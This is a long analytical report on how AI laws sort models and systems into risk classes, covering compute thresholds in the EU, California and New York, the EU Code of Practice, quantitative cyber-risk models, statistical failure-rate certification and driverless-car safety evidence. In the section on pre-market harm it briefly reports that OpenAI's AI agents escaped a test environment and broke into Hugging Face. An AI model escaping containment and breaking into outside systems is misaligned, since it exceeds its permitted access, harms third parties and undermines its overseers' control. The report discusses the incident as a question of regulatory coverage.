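The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51* page, which gives the text as amended in July 2026, lists two ways a model can enter the systemic-risk class. The model can have "high impact capabilities", as measured by benchmarks and similar tools, or the European Commission can decide that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The Commission describes high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models so far. Because this standard is relative, a model could drop out of the class when its competitors improve, even if it remains just as useful to a criminal.

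Benchmarks take time to run and people can argue about the results, so Article 51 adds a presumption. A model has high-impact capabilities, unless its provider can show otherwise, if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, which are single steps of arithmetic. Engineers often estimate this number for a language model with a rule of thumb:

Operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

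Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are the fragments of text it learns from. A model with 200 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens would need

6 × (2 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 1.8 × 10^25

operations. That is above the line, and the developer would know it before training began.

Under Article 52, the provider of such a model must notify the Commission within two weeks, and may argue that the model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. Annex XIII lists the criteria it must consider, without assigning them weights. They include the model's parameters, training data, compute, input and output types, benchmark results and autonomy, and how many people and businesses use it. A model is presumed to have a high impact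 on the EU market once it is available to 10,000 registered business users in the EU. The number of users therefore matters here, unlike in the Annex III test.

### The 10^26 line in California and New York

California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, sets a compute threshold ten times higher, covering general models whose training took more than 10^26 operations. That total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification, according to the law firm Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). Only developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework.

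SB 53 aims to prevent catastrophic risk, which the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* describes as harm on the scale of at least 50 people dead or seriously injured, or $1 billion in damage. The risk must also be "foreseeable and material". The law therefore sets a level of loss, as a chance constraint does, but no maximum probability.

New York's RAISE Act also uses a compute threshold of 10^26 operations. While it was a bill, it had a dollar threshold as well, as the policy tracker MultiState noted in *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after agreeing on amendments that brought it closer to California's law, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois has a similar framework, according to *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, Singer and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment.

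| Training operations | European Union | California and New York |
|---|---|---|
| 5 × 10^24 | No presumption, but the Commission may designate the model | Not a frontier model |
| 5 × 10^25 | Presumed systemic-risk model | Not a frontier model |
| 5 × 10^26 | Presumed systemic-risk model | Frontier model |

California's legislators recognized that their threshold might miss some risky models. Their statute, reproduced in ETO AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), includes a finding that models from smaller companies or behind the frontier may one day pose significant catastrophic risk, and that the state may then need another law.

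### Training compute as a stand-in for risk

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which experts wrote at the governor's request, lists three advantages that compute has for a regulator: fairly authoritative methods exist for measuring it, a developer can estimate it before building the model, and the companies that run data centres may be able to verify it. No measure of harm has all three. Expected loss takes time to observe and, unlike a count of operations, depends on values that someone has to choose.

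The same report advises against using compute alone, and a disclosure from Anthropic on 4 December 2026 strongly supports that advice. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, its chief science officer wrote that most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, had used less than 10^26 operations, and many "considerably less" (Kaplan, 2026). The LessWrong thread *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) relays a clarification that the figure includes training after the first stage. One reply there points out that "most" leaves room for Anthropic's largest models to have used more. Even so, several of the world's most capable models probably fell outside California's definition, which was meant to cover them.

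They may still be above the EU's threshold, since "under 10^26" could mean 9 × 10^25. Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10^25 for large developers since June, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report on remarks by co-founder Sam McCandlish. He expects this lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most of its rivals, because he thinks Anthropic trains more efficiently. The investor David Sacks objects that a federal bill with the same threshold would eventually "sweep in most of Silicon Valley" (24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns*, 2026). A revenue minimum like California's would answer much of that objection, but it would also exempt a small company with a dangerous model.

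Any fixed compute threshold will go out of date, because developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less compute. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* collects three estimates, which imply that the compute needed for a given level of performance halves every six to eight months. At that rate, it falls tenfold in 20 to 27 months. A developer could then match today's 10^26 model with 10^25 operations, and California's law would cover only the older model.

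Meanwhile, developers keep spending more, so a fixed compute threshold also covers more models each year. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecasts that this growth will accelerate and could strain regulators. Some of those models will be unremarkable for their time. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that xAI's Grok 4 had more pretraining data than any earlier model, yet testers did not find it markedly better than smaller rivals. Article 51 requires the Commission to amend the thresholds when necessary to keep up with the state of the art, but in July 2026 the compute threshold was still 10^25.

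Training compute also excludes inference, the compute a model uses when it answers. A model can often solve more when it works on a problem for an hour than when it works for a minute. In *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), Toby Ord warns that this could make a model below the threshold as capable as those above it. He adds that many techniques plateau, so someone who gave a GPT-4-level model 100,000 times more inference compute might be unable to use most of it. He suggests a second, lower threshold, such as 10^24 operations, for models whose later training lets them benefit from long inference. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), no existing threshold regime attaches a duty to inference.

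A developer can also deliberately stay under a compute threshold by training a small model on the outputs of a large one, a method called distillation, or by reusing parts of existing models. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that distillation may keep models with comparable capabilities below the threshold. This resembles risk hacking, though most developers who use these methods are probably just trying to save money.

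Compute is also harder to verify than it first appears. It is hard to dispute for someone who has the data centre's records, but developers keep their compute secret for competitive reasons. McCandlish said outsiders had generally overestimated Anthropic's, so a regulator who relied on public estimates would have been wrong about some of the world's best-known models. In November 2026, three policy organisations, supported by researchers including Stuart Russell, urged EU leaders to build the capacity to verify compute and test results, because the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves (Uuk, 2026, in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

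Even a perfect count of training operations would not measure risk in the engineer's sense. Suppose one company offers a model through a monitored service that blocks requests for malware, and another publishes an identical model for anyone to download and modify. Both took 5 × 10^25 operations to train, but the probability of harm, the number of uses and the chance of stopping a criminal all differ. *A False Confidence in the EU AI Act* (Khutsishvili, 2025) argues more broadly that the Act treats systemic risk mainly as a technical property of the model and neglects the institutions and conditions around it.

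The better defence of compute thresholds is that they are used only to identify which developers must examine their models more closely. A developer whose model is flagged wrongly has to do some paperwork and testing, and can contest the result. Missing a model is more serious because its provider may never have to assess it. In Europe, the main remedy is the Commission's power to designate models. California's law provides no such power over models below 10^26, so it depends much more on the threshold being right.

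Kaplan's article discusses a different yardstick, pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training, not harm. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed that laboratories agree on limits based partly on this loss, and cross each one only when they can understand and monitor their models well enough. Pretraining loss falls when algorithms improve, so it reflects progress that a count of operations does not. But it does not depend on reinforcement learning, the stage in which models learn much of their skill at coding and science. A developer could therefore make a model much better at writing attack software without changing its pretraining loss.

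### The Code of Practice, step by step

Once a model is in the systemic-risk class, assessing it depends on judgement rather than a compute count. The Commission published a voluntary Code of Practice in July 2025 to help providers meet their duties, and OpenAI and Anthropic have signed it. The example below applies the procedure in the Code's Safety and Security chapter to an invented model that might help criminals with ransomware (software that locks a victim's files until they pay).

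1. **Identify the risk.** Every signatory must consider four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over the model; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. It must also look for others. The ransomware falls under cyber offence.
2. **Analyse and model it.** The provider tests the model, describes the routes from the model to the harm, and estimates the harm's probability and severity. One route might be that a small gang uses the model to break into hospitals that it could not have attacked before.
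3. **Define tiers.** The tiers must be measurable and based on capabilities, with at least one that the model has not reached. They may also take account of the model's tendencies or of risk estimates. Here, the provider defines its top tier as completing a simulated attack on a company's network in at least 50% of attempts.
4. **Set acceptance criteria.** The provider explains in advance how the tiers determine whether the risk is acceptable. It might decide to release a model in the top tier only to vetted customers.
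5. **Add a safety margin.** The margin has to allow for weak tests, later improvements and safeguards that fail. The provider treats the top tier as reached at 40%.
6. **Decide.** If the risk is acceptable, the provider may go ahead. If not, it must add safeguards and assess the model again, or restrict or withhold it.

Suppose the model completes 38% of attempts, so it just passes. The testers then allow it more compute per attempt, and it completes 44%. Because of the margin, the invented provider would now have to treat its model as being in the top tier, which the first test alone would not have shown. *More compute, more capability*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, reports that raising the compute limit changed measured capability in real tests.

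The margin of ten percentage points applies to test results, and nobody knows how many hospitals it would save from an attack. The Code calls for probability and severity in the second step, but it accepts a word such as "moderate", a cell in a matrix or a range of percentages and euros. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes these examples as high-level and finds no specific guidance on presenting estimates without hiding uncertainty. A provider may also leave the estimate out of its tiers, because they are only required to include capability.

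Developers have already chosen very different units. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) collects examples from their own published frameworks:

| Developer | Measure in its framework |
|---|---|
| Magic (2024) | Attacks become ten times cheaper for malicious actors |
| Meta (2025) | The model finds flaws that would take an expert team a month or more |
| OpenAI (2023, since removed) | Operators more than double their productivity on key cyber tasks |
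| xAI (2025) | More than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage |

Only xAI's line refers directly to harm. The others describe help to an attacker, and their wording alone doesn't show which is strictest.

There is still a good argument for capability tiers. Testers can measure a capability before anyone gets hurt, whereas there is no record from which to estimate the probability of a first AI-assisted catastrophe. The approach is also close to severity-first, because a model that could help someone build a biological weapon gets attention even if few people would try. The drawback is that the provider largely writes its own tiers. *Beyond Training* cites the critic Carey, who argues that the Act leaves critical parts of defining risk to private companies. As a remedy, the Code requires signatories to separate four responsibilities, which the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation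 in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) lists as risk oversight, risk ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. That could stop a product manager from approving their own release, but everyone involved would still work for the same company.

### Putting a price on AI-enabled cyberattacks

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, think capability tiers skip the quantity that matters. If nobody measures the risk itself, they argue, nobody can know how far a safeguard reduces it or whether it is sufficient. They built models of nine kinds of cyberattack, each of which estimates the expected economic damage per year from four factors:

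Annual damage = attackers × attempts per attacker × probability of success × damage per success

These invented numbers illustrate the calculation for one kind of ransomware.

| Factor | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 50 | 60 |
| Attempts per group per year | 20 | 30 |
| Probability of success | 5% | 8% |
| Damage per success | $400,000 | $500,000 |
| Expected annual damage | $20 million | $72 million |

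The damage rises 3.6 times, although no single factor doubles. Errors multiply in the same way, so if the experts overestimated each of the four figures in the second column by 25%, the true damage would be about $29 million.

For the first column, Murray and colleagues used threat reports, past cases and expert review. They broke each attack into steps, such as getting into a network and running malicious software, and gave each step a probability. For the second column, they started from two benchmarks, Cybench and BountyBench, which test AI systems on security tasks. They asked experts how the four factors would change if a model could solve tasks of a given difficulty. They then used Monte Carlo simulation, drawing thousands of combinations from the experts' ranges, to produce a spread of results for each scenario.

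In the models, the AI of the time appeared to increase expected damage in seven of the nine scenarios. The estimates rose significantly further for a hypothetical AI that could reliably do every benchmark task. None of the four factors dominated. Murray and colleagues published detailed numbers so that other people could see exactly where they disagree, but they do not yet recommend using those numbers to make decisions.

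That caution is justified, because the step from a benchmark score to real attacks rests almost entirely on expert guesses. Nine specialists gave estimates for only one of the nine scenarios, in two rounds with a discussion in between. For the other eight, the team used language models to simulate experts, and one human expert looked for implausible answers. The models' probabilities roughly matched the human ones, but the models often predicted smaller increases in the number and cost of attacks. They also gave lower estimates of total risk, with less uncertainty, and the gap in total risk widened as the benchmark tasks got harder. For the most capable AI, where a regulator would most want a reliable figure, the result therefore depends heavily on whether people or language models made the estimates.

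The spread of results is also easy to misread. According to the companion paper, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), an expert's range reflects uncertainty about a factor's value and leaves out the factor's natural variation. If the simulation's 95th percentile is $200 million, then 95% of the simulated estimates of average annual damage fall below $200 million. A 95% value at risk of $200 million would instead mean that damage stays below that figure in 95% of years. Damage in an actual year could be far worse than the average even if all the experts agreed.

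*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) goes further and estimates, in dollars, the total extra cyber harm from public access to a model as capable as Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. For comparison, it puts the extra harm at about $49.9 billion for weaker models, which failed all ten attempts at a test attack. One input to the Mythos estimate is a success rate of 6 out of 10, whereas an earlier evaluation had found 3 out of 10. With only ten attempts, 6 successes are compatible with a true rate from about 26% to 88%.

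The amount of existing cyber harm is even less certain. The same paper repeats the calculation for $100 billion, $500 billion and $1,000 billion a year. Because it treats additional attacks as a fraction of existing ones, its estimate should change roughly in proportion to this baseline, so the choice of baseline alone could change the result tenfold. A regulator could still use such a calculation to compare two safeguards, since an error in the baseline would affect both estimates, but it would be a poor basis for deciding whether an AI model falls just above or below a fixed amount of damage.

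### Harm before a model reaches the market

The tiers and risk models may not help if the duties begin too late. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* explains that Article 2(8) of the Act excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and that the definition of a general-purpose model has a similar exception. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Lawyers disagree about whether the Act applies to a case like this.

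Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that some of them think the exemption puts testing out of the law's reach. The Commission told Soares (2026), for *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, that the duties apply to a model "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement". Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher in Brussels, told Soares that there is no clear consensus and described the Act as product legislation, built around the moment when something goes on the market. Article 2(8) says that testing in real-world conditions is not exempt, but the Act defines such testing as a trial of a system for its intended purpose, and an escape does not fit that definition well.

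The Commission may soon answer this question officially. It could open formal investigations in December or January, and people familiar with the matter think it could treat the incidents as a failure of risk assessment during internal research (Stanciuc, 2026, in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). If the narrow reading prevails, a provider could owe no duties under the Act for harm a model does to outsiders before release. The Commission's reading would close much of this gap, but its requirements for a model the developer never intends to sell are less clear.

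California's legislators dealt with this more directly. Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* notes that SB 53 requires a developer's safety framework to cover its internal use of frontier models and the security of unreleased ones. But that duty starts at 10^26 training operations. On the narrow reading of the EU's exemption, a developer could train a highly capable model with 5 × 10^25 operations, keep it for internal use, and fall outside the frontier rules in both California and the EU.

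## Setting a failure limit by law and testing against it

Legislators could tie a legal class to measured harm by writing a maximum failure rate into the law. A public authority would set the rate, and the developer would have to show by testing that its system stays within it. Levy and Perl (2026) develop this idea for AI in *Bounding the Black Box*. They argue that the AI Act and similar laws require systems to be safe before release but don't specify how much risk is acceptable or how to check it.

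Article 9(8) of the Act already requires testing against thresholds set in advance, but the provider chooses them. Suppose an authority had required 95% confidence that a credit model wrongly refuses at most 4% of reliable applicants. The model in the earlier example, which refused 3.5% of 2,000 reliable applicants, would have failed because the margin for chance takes its rate above 4%. The provider could have improved the model or tested it on more such applicants, with about 3,700 being enough if the rate had stayed at 3.5%, but it could not have relaxed the requirement.

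### Levy and Perl's two stages

In the first stage, the authority sets a failure limit and a domain of use, which is the range of variation the system must cope with, such as changes in wording, lighting or sensor noise. Levy and Perl treat the limit as a value judgement that engineers cannot make alone. They compare it to a speed limit, which a society sets knowing that some people will still die on the roads. The authority must publish the failure limit and the domain before anyone tests the system.

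In the second stage, the developer uses two existing statistical tools, RoMA and gRoMA, to calculate an upper bound on the system's failure rate. The system passes if the bound is no higher than the limit. The tools use only the system's inputs and outputs, so an outside body could repeat the test without access to the model's internals. The developer must test again after any material update or change of use.

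Their example is an automatic emergency brake that uses a neural network to detect pedestrians. They take the limit from aviation: at most 10^-9 failures per hour, or one in a billion hours. The authority treats this as a budget and divides it among the conditions that could make the brake fail:

Total failure rate ≈ sum over conditions of (share of time in that condition × failure rate in it)

Levy and Perl assume sensor noise is present 100% of the time but give no figures for the other conditions, so the rest of the numbers below are invented.

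| Condition | Share of driving time | Failures allowed per billion hours in that condition | Contribution to the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glare | 5% | 4 | 0.2 |
| Scratched lens | 1% | 20 | 0.2 |
| Sensor noise | 100% | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Total | | | 1.0 |

The brake is allowed to fail more often with a scratched lens because lenses are rarely scratched. Engineers can then work through the conditions one at a time, but the total is only as accurate as the estimates of how often each condition occurs. In a sunnier region with glare 20% of the time, the total would rise to 1.6 and the same brake would exceed the limit. The total also leaves out the extra failures that occur when conditions make each other worse, as when a scratched lens scatters the glare, unless someone lists the combination separately.

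### How RoMA estimates rare failures

*RoMA* (Levy and Katz, 2021) is a tool for estimating how often small random changes to an input make a neural network give a wrong answer.

1. Take an image that the network classifies correctly and make about 1,000 randomly altered copies, none of them changed by more than a set amount.
2. Run the copies through the network and record, for each one, the highest confidence it gives to any wrong label.
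3. Check whether these scores follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. If they do not, rescale them with a formula called the Box-Cox transformation and check again. If they still do not, stop without an answer.
4. Work out how many standard deviations lie between the average score and the score that counts as a failure. The bell curve then gives the probability of a failure.

In one example, the scores for 10,000 copies averaged 0.499, with a standard deviation of 0.059. Levy and Katz counted a wrong label as a failure only if its confidence was above 0.6, which is about 1.7 standard deviations above the average. About 4% of a bell curve lies above that point, and this is the estimated failure rate.

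At a failure rate of 4%, about 400 of the 10,000 copies should fail, so an engineer could estimate the rate without a bell curve by counting them. The curve matters when failures are so rare that the sample contains none. RoMA then has to estimate the failure rate by extrapolating from the shape of the ordinary scores.

The threshold of 0.6 also excludes mistakes made with lower confidence. Levy and Katz reason that a safety-critical system should warn its operator when its confidence is low. But an emergency brake must act before an operator could respond, so missing a pedestrian with 55% confidence could be as dangerous as missing one with 95%.

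RoMA's result applies to one image. *gRoMA* (Levy, Yerushalmi and Katz, 2023) extends the method to a whole category, such as aeroplanes, by averaging the results for a sample of images. It skips images that the network already misclassifies. The network they tested misclassified 6.3% of its unaltered test images, yet its robustness scores for the ten categories were all between 99.52% and 99.91%.

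Levy and Perl keep this rule for the brake. Under it, a brake that missed one pedestrian in 16 in perfect conditions could still get an excellent score, because the test would include only the other 15.

### What it takes to prove one failure in a billion

gRoMA allows for chance with Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far a sample average is likely to be from the true average. For results between 0 and 1, it gives

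Upper bound = observed failure rate + √(ln(1/α) / (2n))

Here n is the number of independent tests and 1 − α is the confidence level. Levy and Perl use a limit of 10^-9 at 99% confidence as an example and note that a developer can calculate the sample size in advance, but they do not give the result. Even if the system never fails in testing, the second term alone must be no more than 10^-9, so

n = ln(100) / (2 × (10^-9)²) ≈ 2.3 × 10^18

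At 1,000 tests a second, this would take about 73 million years.

Levy and Perl acknowledge that Hoeffding's inequality is very conservative. For rare failures, an engineer can instead ask how long a run without any failure would have to be. If the true failure rate were exactly 10^-9, the probability of a clean run would fall to 1% when

(1 − 10^-9)^n = 0.01, so n ≈ 4.6 × 10^9

At the same speed, this takes 53 days. If one test failed, the developer would need about 6.6 billion tests.

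| Failure limit, at 99% confidence | Tests needed if none fails | Tests needed with Hoeffding's inequality if none fails |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 459 | 23,026 |
| 0.1% | 4,603 | 2.3 million |
| 10^-6 | 4.6 million | 2.3 × 10^12 |
| 10^-9 | 4.6 billion | 2.3 × 10^18 |

A limit of 1% might suit software that sorts job applications, and either method could test it. For the brake, even 4.6 billion tests would be hard to run, because each one must be an independent sample from the domain of use. A computer can add noise to the same 100 photographs 4.6 billion times, but the developer would learn only about those photographs. To learn about pedestrians in general, the developer would need billions of different scenes.

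gRoMA's own evaluation used 100 images per category and accepted an error of five percentage points, which is 50 million times the brake's limit. Even that was ambitious. If scores can lie anywhere between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality allows up to a 61% chance that an average of 100 scores is more than five points too high. Levy and colleagues reported error probabilities below 0.16% because they assumed that all scores lie within five standard deviations of the average. The inequality requires a range that is certain, so their guarantee is only as good as that assumption.

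RoMA's bell curve doesn't replace the missing tests, because RoMA would be extrapolating beyond its data. Only one case in a billion lies more than about six standard deviations above the average, and the highest of 1,000 scores is usually only a little over three above it. Even with a perfect bell curve, estimating the standard deviation 5% too low would make a failure rate of about 6.1 in a billion look like one in a billion.

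A departure from the curve could cause a much larger error. Suppose the scores follow it except in one copy out of 100,000, where a reflection hides the pedestrian. A sample of 1,000 copies has a 99% chance of containing no such copy. RoMA could then estimate a failure rate of 10^-9 when the true rate was 10,000 times higher. Levy and Perl acknowledge that sampling could miss a narrow but catastrophic weakness, so an unsafe system could be certified.

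### How accurate RoMA has been so far

*Towards Robust LLMs* (Levy, Ashrov and Katz, 2025) compared RoMA with an exact method on six small networks. RoMA's estimates were within one percentage point of the true failure rates, but those rates ranged from about 10% to 95%, where simple counting also works well. For one network, RoMA estimated 9.64% when the true rate was 10.60%, and underestimating the failure rate is the unsafe kind of error.

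Levy and Perl take this accuracy to confirm that statistical testing can meet the demands of critical systems. They cite aviation's collision-avoidance networks as an example of networks small enough to check exactly. But in the 2025 experiments, the exact method ran out of time on all five collision-avoidance networks, so there was no true rate to compare with RoMA's estimates.

The same researchers also tested two language models that judge whether a sentence is positive or negative. They estimated how often a typing error left the judgement correct, then checked the estimates against every possible single-character error. The estimates were off by 0.17 and 0.10 percentage points. That is accurate enough for most purposes, but the larger error is 1.7 million times the brake's limit. The scores did not follow a bell curve either, even after rescaling, so RoMA offered no guarantee.

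This problem was common in Levy and Katz's experiments, where fewer than 13% of 10,000 images produced a bell curve without rescaling. Even with rescaling, RoMA returned no result in 10% of cases in one experiment and 18% in another.

When this happens, Levy and Perl suggest narrowing the domain of use, for example by testing a language model on synonyms instead of typing errors. That may restore the guarantee, but only for inputs that meet the method's statistical assumptions, and users will still make typing errors. It could also invite risk hacking, with developers looking for a domain in which their system passes. Levy and Perl would require the certificate to flag the inputs it does not cover, which would help if buyers read it. They also hope that later versions can use conformal methods, which do not assume a bell curve.

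### Failures per hour and failures per image

The brake's limit is a rate per hour, but RoMA estimates a probability per altered image. Suppose the camera takes ten images a second, or 36,000 an hour. If each image failed independently with probability 10^-9, the probability of at least one failure in an hour would be about 3.6 × 10^-5, 36,000 times the limit. To meet the limit, the probability per image would have to be about 2.8 × 10^-14.

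That conversion may be too strict. Misreading one image in ten does not necessarily delay braking, and failures tend to occur in consecutive images, because glare that hides a pedestrian in one image will probably hide them in the next. The authority would have to specify whether its limit applies to misread images, missed pedestrians or collisions.

Levy and Perl could have resolved this in their braking case, but they report no measured results for it and give no number of images, failure rate or verdict. They call it a structured proof of concept and leave certifying a real system to future work. RoMA's published results are also far from the target of 10^-9. The lowest failure rate Levy and Katz found for any category was 0.61%, for trucks, about six million times the target.

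The example also causes a legal problem. Levy and Perl present the certificate as evidence of compliance with Articles 9 and 15 of the AI Act, but those articles do not apply directly to cars, which the Act leaves to vehicle legislation. The certificate would better suit AI in a medical device or a use listed in Annex III. Even there, it would cover only part of what the Act requires, because Article 15 also concerns deliberate attacks, which RoMA leaves out.

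### Limits in aviation and vehicle law

Aviation regulators have used a numerical limit for decades. According to Levy and Katz, the probability of a catastrophic failure should not exceed 10^-9 per hour of operation. Regulators derived the figure from accident records. Serious accidents used to happen about once per million flight hours, and faults in aircraft systems caused about a tenth of them, or one per ten million hours. Regulators wanted new designs to do no worse. They assumed that an airliner had about 100 ways to fail catastrophically and divided that rate among them, which gave 10^-9 per hour for each.

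Manufacturers show that an aircraft meets the limit by calculating its failure rate from the failure rates of its parts, rather than by flying it for a billion hours. If three independent computers each fail in one hour out of 1,000, all three fail in the same hour only once in a billion hours. Testers can confirm each computer's rate with about 4,600 hours of failure-free running. Three copies of the same neural network would not give this protection, because glare that made one fail would probably make them all fail.

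Aviation regulators do not test software against the failure limit either. Under the standard DO-178, developers must document and trace how they wrote and checked it. Levy and Perl credit the standard with an extraordinary record, saying that no commercial crash has been attributed to a failure of software certified under it. That claim depends on what counts as a software failure. In the Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people, flight-control software pushed the nose down in response to a faulty sensor reading, as its designers had specified. Testing the software against its specification would not have revealed this danger, because the specification itself was the problem.

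Levy and Perl write that no major jurisdiction has yet acted to set acceptable failure rates for high-risk AI. The EU has come close for driverless vehicles. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) covers the approval of fully automated vehicles, such as driverless shuttles on fixed routes, but not an emergency brake in an ordinary car. In a footnote, the Commission suggests a limit of 10^-7 deaths per hour of operation, or one death in ten million hours, based on accident data for buses, coaches, lorries and cars.

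The figure is only indicative. The manufacturer defines its own acceptance criteria, taking into account accident data, careful human driving and the state of the art. The manufacturer may use another measure if it can show that the vehicle poses no "unreasonable risk", which the European Commission defines as more risk than a manually driven vehicle in comparable conditions. The indicative figure is 100 times looser than the limit for the imagined brake, but it applies to deaths instead of failures, and most failures are not fatal.

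A manufacturer could not easily prove even 10^-7 by driving, because it would need about 30 million hours without a death to reach 95% confidence. The approval authority therefore relies on tests of particular traffic situations, audits of the manufacturer's safety management, checks on its simulations and reports from vehicles in service. Some of the tests have precise limits. For example, a vehicle travelling at up to 60 km/h must avoid hitting a pedestrian who crosses in plain view at up to 5 km/h.

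*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* amended these rules in March 2026 but kept the 10^-7 figure. It added requirements for cars that park themselves, which may not exceed 30 km/h while parking. The approval authority sets the pass and fail criteria for these cars. This is closer to what Levy and Perl want, although the criteria apply to test manoeuvres and need not include a failure rate.

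### What driverless miles can establish

In 2016, Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the research organisation RAND, calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that they cause no more deaths than human drivers. Americans had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. With the same formula as for a clean run of tests, the distance at 95% confidence is

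n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − 1.09 × 10^-8) ≈ 275 million miles

without a single death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years. To estimate the death rate to within 20%, testers would have to observe about 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles and about 400 years. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone could not establish safety before release.

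By the end of June 2026, cars from the driverless-taxi company Waymo had travelled 271.3 million miles without a human driver, almost exactly the distance in the RAND calculation. Passing RAND's test also requires that nobody die over that distance. Waymo's comparison with human drivers combines deaths with serious injuries, and its figures imply about three crashes causing either, against about 58 for human drivers over the same distance. At the 2013 national rate, human driving would have led to only about three deaths in that many miles, so even a record of no deaths would be weak evidence about deaths alone.

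The evidence on injuries is much stronger. Kalra and Paddock had expected this, because injuries are common enough to measure after a few million miles. Waymo reports 82% fewer crashes with any injury (about 183 instead of 1,024) and 93% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians.

Waymo made the comparison itself, but it used crash reports that the company must file with federal regulators, and other researchers can download the data. An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety also found an advantage. It analysed about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024 and found 68% fewer crashes serious enough to report to the police, according to Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026). Austin was the exception, with a higher rate than human drivers. Waymo's figures show 84% fewer injury crashes there, but they cover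 a later period and a different kind of crash.

These results apply to the places and roads where the cars drove. The human benchmark excludes freeways, and none of the five cities gets much snow. Analysts have also pointed out that the cars use only urban roads mapped in advance (Quartz, 2026). Waymo adjusts for the parts of each city where its cars drive but not for the time of day. The total also combines miles driven by successive versions of the software, so the results don't automatically apply to a new version.

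The cars also drove those miles after release, too late to apply a limit meant to control release. Waymo says these comparisons are not meant to establish whether its cars are "safe enough". It decides that before release with a safety case, a structured argument supported by test results.

A regulator could deal with the timing by approving a small fleet first and a larger one after the evidence comes in. The EU caps most driverless vehicles at 1,500 registrations of each type per year, which at least limits how many people an unproven system can harm. If 1,500 vehicles drove day and night, they would complete the 30 million hours in a little over two years.

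### What a certificate leaves out

A certificate like Levy and Perl's is valid only within its domain of use. If the authority specified glare and sensor noise but not snow, the certificate would provide no assurance in snow. Levy and Perl suggest that the car monitor its surroundings and stop safely when conditions fall outside that domain. This would help with heavy snow, which a car can probably detect, but would help less with a hazard that neither the authority nor the developer had thought of.

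Levy and Perl also state that their certificate does not cover fairness. A credit model could refuse every self-employed applicant and still do well on RoMA's test, because small changes to an application would not alter its answer. gRoMA would skip the reliable applicants the model refused, since the model had already got them wrong. An authority could set a separate limit on wrong refusals for each group, but checking that limit would need a different test, based on who repays.

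The certificate doesn't cover misuse either, because RoMA assumes that inputs vary at random, while an attacker searches for an input that makes the system fail. If one pattern in a billion hides a pedestrian from the camera, a random test will probably miss it, but someone who finds it can print it on a jacket and use it repeatedly.

The authority's right to set the limit may be the hardest part to settle. Levy and Perl want public deliberation first, and then want bodies such as ISO and IEEE to turn the agreed limits into technical standards. They do not specify who should take part or how to resolve disagreements. Aviation regulators could start from an accident record and a widely shared wish for fewer crashes. Most uses in Annex III have no comparable record, and for some of them people disagree about what counts as a failure. To set a limit on discriminatory refusals of credit, an authority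 would have to say publicly how many it would allow, and people who see rights as strict limits would object to any number above zero.

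## Moving between numbers and classes

A failure limit turns a measured rate into one of two classes, pass or fail. Risk assessors often want more than two, so they rate a hazard's probability and severity and look up the pair in a risk matrix, a coloured grid whose cells read "low", "medium" or "high". Governments and companies use these grids in areas as different as highway construction and terrorism. In AI, the Code of Practice for general-purpose models accepts a cell in a matrix as an estimate of risk, and Novelli and colleagues use a grid to choose one of the AI Act's tiers.

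### What a risk matrix loses

Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, found mathematically that these grids can rank hazards in the wrong order. In the simplest, a two-by-two grid, probability and severity each run from 0 to 1 and count as low below 0.5 and high above it. A hazard is low-risk if both are low, high-risk if both are high, and medium-risk otherwise.

| Hazard | Probability | Severity | Expected loss | Class |
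|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.2401 | Low |
| Y | 0.51 | 0.01 | 0.0051 | Medium |
| Z | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.2601 | High |

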